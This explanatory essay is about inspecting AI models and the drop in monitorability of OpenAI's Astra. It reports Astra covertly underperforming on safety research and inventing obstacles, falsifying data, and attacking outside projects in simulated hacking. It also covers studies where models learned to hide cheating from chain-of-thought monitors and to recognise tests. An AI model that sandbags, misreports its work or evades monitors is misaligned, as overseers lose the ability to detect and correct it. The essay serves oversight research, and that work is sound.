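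Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of OpenAI's measures of alignment. The company replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with both models and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI cites such results to explain why it was confident enough to release a model that is harder to monitor.

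This comparison is somewhat circular because a monitor counted the misbehaviour. If it had caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have behaved equally badly. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, especially since monitors that see only actions did better with Astra. But the comparison would be more convincing if it did not depend on a monitor that may have become less sensitive.

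Outside evaluators had mixed results. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat this as substantial evidence of good alignment, since Astra often remarked that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. The UK institute found that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to attack outside software projects during simulated hacking exercises. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rate fell sharply when the instructions stated the limits of the task more clearly.

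In November, OpenAI reported that Astra had been underperforming without being told to. When its researchers used the model for safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. Most of these sessions showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag them as misaligned, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

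To check the suspicion, OpenAI wrote pairs of technically identical programming tasks. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, because the gap nearly vanished when it excluded every case where the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

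The motive may therefore have been harmless, but the inspection still failed. A later inspection, done once somebody knew what to look for, was more successful. It only required giving identical copies of Astra the same work under two different descriptions, not reading Astra's reasoning or matching its skill.

The decline in monitorability has not clearly reversed. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can apparently still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

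### When the gap is too wide

OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it gave no figure for that limit. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI systems, wants AI companies to agree on shared limits so that they don't compete by releasing ever less transparent models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

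One way to set such a limit is to start from the risk that a developer would accept after a clean result. Suppose it believes that 20% of systems have a serious hidden fault and wants to reduce this to 1% among systems that pass inspection. Even with no false alarms, the inspection has to catch 96% of the faults. With the human auditors' false-alarm rate of 35%, it has to catch more than 97%. If it catches a smaller share of realistic planted faults than required, the gap is too wide for that purpose. If it flags faulty and sound systems equally often, a clean result leaves the estimated risk at 20%.

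Tests that instruct a model to evade its monitors give an earlier warning. Once a model can reliably do this, a lack of alarms no longer shows that it has behaved well. The developer is then relying on the model not trying to evade them, which requires separate evidence about its aims. Astra seems to have reached this point for sandbagging, but not for sabotage under a monitor with access to everything it does.

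A developer can also keep old work and have stronger auditors recheck it. If a new auditor finds serious faults in a tenth of the projects that an older one passed, the gap was wider than it seemed at the time. Such rechecks come too late for the newest and most capable model, which may not yet have a stronger auditor.

The most direct evidence comes from faults discovered by means other than inspection. Iraq's programme was discovered through a war, Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on it, and researchers noticed Astra's underperformance because their projects had stalled. A developer could count such cases systematically. If customers and staff come across 20 serious faults by chance, and inspections had already found 5 of them, the inspections are catching roughly 25% of serious faults. Unlike a test with planted faults, this method measures detection of faults that arose naturally.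 But the estimate is probably too high, because a fault that the system hides well from inspectors is also less likely to be found by chance.

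## Building and correcting the system so that it can still be inspected

The IAEA can report a state that breaks its agreement, and the Security Council can penalise that state, but neither can change what the government wants. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but its own leaders made that decision. A developer that finds a fault in an AI system can change the system. The developer can also decide, before training starts, how easy the system will be to inspect.

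The ability to build and correct AI systems could make inspecting them more reliable than inspecting states can be. But a developer who corrects a system until it passes a check may only have taught it to pass that check.

### What a developer can do about a fault

The cheapest response to misbehaviour is usually to retrain the system. The developer collects cases in which the model misbehaved and trains it towards better answers. The model keeps most of its skills, so little of the money spent on it is wasted. But training acts only on behaviour that somebody scores. A model that stops writing insecure code in the scored cases may still write it in cases unlike those.

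A developer can also return to weights saved before the fault appeared and continue training differently from there. This requires a test that shows when the fault began. During Astra's training, OpenAI tracked how often the model reasoned about its oversight and then acted on that reasoning. It did so partly because such reasoning "may not remain legibly verbalized" as training goes on. Testing an early version might therefore reveal a fault that no longer appears in the finished model's written reasoning.

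Discarding the system and training another by a different method is the most expensive response and wastes a great deal of computing power, but a discarded system cannot learn to hide its fault.

### Why repair can leave more faults than rejection

Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are faulty, and that a check catches 18 of them and passes all 80 sound ones. If the developer discards the 18, it keeps 82 systems, of which 2 are faulty. If it retrains the 18 until they pass, it keeps all 100. If retraining fixes 9 of the 18 and only hides the fault in the other 9, then 11 of the 100 are faulty, made up of the 2 that the check missed at first and the 9 whose faults it can no longer detect.

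A second check that was not used in the retraining might find some of these. In the table, we assume it finds 6 of the 11.

| What the developer does with the 18 flagged systems | Systems it keeps | Faulty systems among them |
|---|---|---|
| Releases them anyway | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Retrains them until they pass | 100 | 11 (11%) |
| Retrains them, then discards 6 that a second check catches | 94 | 5 (5.3%) |
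| Discards them | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |

Retraining is still much better than ignoring the check. But a developer who assumed that a pass meant the same before and after retraining would expect a fault rate of about 2%, when the true rate was 11%. If retraining cures a share *c* of the flagged systems and hides the fault in the rest, the number of faulty systems among the 100 is

2 + 18(1 − *c*)

*c* would have to be about 98% to bring the rate down to the 2.4% that discarding achieves. The check can't measure *c*, because cured systems and concealing ones both pass. A developer could estimate *c* with planted-fault models, because the developer knows what triggers each planted fault and can test whether retraining removed it. The estimate would apply to real faults only if they respond to retraining the same way.

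Discarding systems that fail can also mislead if the developer keeps trying until one passes. Suppose the training method makes every system faulty, and the check misses the fault in 10% of them. The chance that at least one system has passed is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, after seven attempts and 90% after 22. Anyone who saw only the successful attempt would think the method worked. A pass on the first attempt is therefore much better evidence than a pass on the twenty-second.

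### Evidence that training can hide a fault

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to read a model's chain of thought during training, and penalised the model when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises their result as showing that this kind of penalty can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it, so the penalty had made the monitor less able to detect the problem.

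Zhou and Tao show how little a good score means after such training. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write short programs. The model could see one test for each program, while the others were hidden, and it could cheat by writing the visible test's expected result straight into the program. In a run with no monitor, 98.4% of the final programs passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test.

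The researchers then penalised a sign of cheating. They cut the model's reasoning off early, made it answer immediately, and measured how often that answer matched its final one. A model that is going to copy in a test result can settle on its answer almost immediately, whereas one that is working out the problem usually can't. On earlier answers, two versions of this measure separated cheating from honest work with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

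Each version was trained three times, with only the random starting conditions changed. In three of the six runs, between 9% and 16% of programs cheated, and in the other three between 88% and 94% did, although all six ended with a median score of zero, which would suggest complete success. The cheating models had learned to begin with general planning and filler, which pushed the decisive step past the point where the researchers cut the reasoning off. In one version, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score. Only the hidden tests, which were not used in training, distinguished the two groups.

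A third monitor, a linear probe, had scored best of the three in advance, with an AUROC of 0.775. But the researchers had validated it at the end of the model's program, while the training software read it after an extra question and answer that followed the program. There its reading was almost zero from the first recorded step, so the model didn't need to evade it, and every run ended in cheating. A developer can avoid this mistake by running known examples of cheating through the whole training set-up and checking that the monitor flags them.

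These results come from only a few runs on a small model, with a form of cheating that particularly suits the early-answer measure. Training against a monitor also doesn't always fail. Zhou and Tao cite earlier work in the same kind of environment in which models became honest if the penalties for suspicious activations and for drifting from the original model were strong enough. An inspector can't tell from the monitor's score alone which outcome occurred.

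Reasoning may also become uninformative even when training does not penalise suspicious reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes training on mathematics and formal proofs in which monitors became much less accurate even though the reward depended only on the task. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward reduced accuracy further.

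### Better behaviour or better recognition

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried a more direct approach, training models to consider written rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions became much rarer, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and recognising a test made them less likely to act covertly. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, though it is hard to say how much.

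A similar doubt applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year. The rate at which its outputs stated that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite. If a model's conduct improves over the same period, a developer can't attribute the whole improvement to better aims. The developer also can't assume that training in good behaviour caused the awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues also cite work on OpenAI's o3 in which training on skills alone produced reasoning about tests and graders.

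Stated awareness of tests has become a poorer guide with later models. In the UK institute's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessors but recognised them better. By contrast, when OpenAI replayed its staff's past tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so stated awareness can't explain that improvement. Unstated awareness might explain some of it, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

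### Keeping a check independent

The most useful precaution is to keep some checks out of training. OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra was trained. In one, a second model had just refused the agent permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent met an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence than a score on a test that had influenced the model's training, and the second is perhaps more believable because Astra still failed in some runs.

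A test stops being fully independent once a developer sees the result and adjusts its methods, because the next model is then partly a product of that test, even if no one trains on the questions. A new test can also lose its independence if the model works out the test's purpose. OpenAI says that evaluations in which a model reasons about its graders can be treated much like evaluations the model saw in training.

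Tests by different people help for this reason. OpenAI, which trained Astra, also wrote the test with tempting targets on which Astra made no attacks. OpenAI says it built no training tasks to match that test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. In the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which weakens the result as a forecast of real attacks. Still, the difference between no attacks in OpenAI's test and attacks in 60 of the institute's runs shows how much results can depend on who writes the test.

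Another precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the *graders*, the programs that score a model's work during training. A grader that reads the reasoning and lowers the score for a bad intention repeats Baker's experiment by accident. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability was reassuring, and Redwood mostly agreed with it.

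Hiding a model's reasoning from graders is only a partial safeguard. Zhou and Tao cite research in which training made a model's reasoning more obscure, including on other tasks, even though it scored only the model's output. OpenAI also saw Astra's control over its reasoning increase during training, apparently without significant direct grading of that reasoning.

A developer could instead reward reasoning for being informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tests a reward based on

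I(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

which measures how much the reasoning *Z* reveals about the output *O* to someone who already knows the request *X*. If the output is equally predictable with and without the reasoning, the value is zero. With this reward added, monitors stayed accurate. Cheating never emerged on one task and fell substantially on another, though it didn't disappear there. But the measure and the monitors' accuracy no longer moved together once the researchers rewarded the measure. A developer who used this method would still need a separate way to find out whether the monitors worked.

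The simplest precaution is to record every failed check, including the model version, the test, and what the developer changed afterwards. The record lets an outsider tell the first attempt from the twenty-second and see which tests the developer used to guide its repairs. It also makes it possible to apply a rule set in advance, for example that a model that deliberately deceives its developer must be discarded even if it passes later tests. A developer that has spent heavily on the model may find that rule hard to keep.

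### Plants and models designed for inspection

Nuclear engineers can design a plant to be easier to inspect, a practice the IAEA encourages under the name *safeguards by design*. They can limit the routes by which material could leave, reserve places for cameras, and put measuring points where inspectors can reach them. Changing these features after construction may mean cutting into a radioactive building, which is expensive and hard to conceal. Inspectors can also compare the finished plant with the drawings.

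The nearest equivalent in an AI system is a chain of thought that people can read. Developers introduced it because it made models more capable, and the benefit for safety was a coincidence, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out. This safeguard is fragile because a developer that finds a cheaper way to get the same performance has a commercial reason to stop using a readable chain of thought.

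A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so on a long problem it has to write intermediate results into its chain of thought and read them back. A model's *depth* is the number of sequential computing steps between one written token and the next. A deeper model can work out more before it has to write anything.

In a *looped* model, also called a recurrent-depth model, the activations go through some of the layers several times. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that uses its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, for a depth of eight. Reusing layers saves money. The Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some studies found looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning can also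 make it harder for competitors to train a cheaper model on that reasoning.

### The dispute over Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with loops. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). *Neuralese* is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in activations instead of words.

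Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the use of loops. He replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little without writing its reasoning down. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture. In the system card, OpenAI likewise says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

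Some outsiders find this plausible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress the chain of thought. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but making the model larger does that too. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written before the release, likewise says that a 32-layer model looped twice isn't inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without loops.

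Greenblatt's main worry is that OpenAI might be able to use few loops now and many later, perhaps after a small amount of extra training. Researchers have already raised the number of loops in a small model called Huginn, which they trained with up to 32 and ran with 64. An ordinary model can't be adjusted this way, because adding layers means building and training a deeper model. There may be a limit to how many loops are useful. Larger looped models in the published research have used fewer loops, and the largest described in the analysis uses two. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra would benefit from more.

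The comparison with a nuclear plant fails for software changes. Adding an exit to a reprocessing plant leaves marks that an inspector can find, but a developer could change a loop count in software without leaving anything for an outsider to see.

Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose AI safety via debate, objects to the idea that limited depth makes a model safe. Experts on this kind of computation told him that a limit has to be very low to rule much out. A rough figure in the analysis supports him. In experiments on open models, about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the length about six times as great. The researchers have little confidence in the exact number, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one, but "within a factor of two" could still conceal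 a substantial change.

Others care more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, although this was before Pachocki gave his figure for depth.

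Pachocki's figure makes it unlikely that Astra does most of its long reasoning in hidden form, but loops may still have contributed to the decline in monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose together with its ability to work without writing any. Extra depth could increase that ability, but so could better training or a larger model. Comparing two models that differ only in their loops would help show whether loops contributed to the decline.

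### Who checks the builder?

The company that decides how to train, repair and design a model also earns money when the model passes inspection. This incentive can distort the inspection even if nobody lies. Staff who want the model released may stop retraining as soon as the score looks good, report the test that went best, or decide that an early failure was a mistake in the test. With Astra, the design that critics fear was also expected to lower costs.

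The operator of a nuclear plant also has an interest in passing inspection, but the IAEA brings its own seals, cameras and instruments. Outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI for information about how deep Astra is. When Hashim asked the company for more detail, it referred him back to Pachocki's post.

In 2025 Pachocki co-wrote a paper calling on developers to measure and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, such a report becomes a filing to the European Commission's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Regulators can hold a company to its filing, but the filing is based on the developer's own measurements. To check those measurements, the Commission would have to use its power to evaluate models.

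Redwood's review of the grading accident is a small example of outside verification. Its researchers examined OpenAI's evidence, discussed it with OpenAI's staff and published their own assessment. They have offered to do the same for other companies. Such a review can find weak arguments, but it begins only when a company discloses a problem, and the reviewers may depend on the company for the evidence. Kokotajlo wants an industry standard for monitorability with technical specifications. Such a standard could require companies to state how many loops a model can use, how well it performs at each setting, and whether any grader has seen its reasoning. But outsiders couldn't confirm the answers without access to the model and the training records.

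An outside body could also keep a test secret, tell the developer only whether the model passed, and limit the number of attempts. In the earlier example of a method that always produces faulty systems, three attempts give a 27% chance of a false pass, compared with 90% for 22 attempts. The developer would learn little it could train against, but also little about what to repair. The evaluator might therefore explain a failure in full and then retire that test, though it would have to keep inventing new ones.
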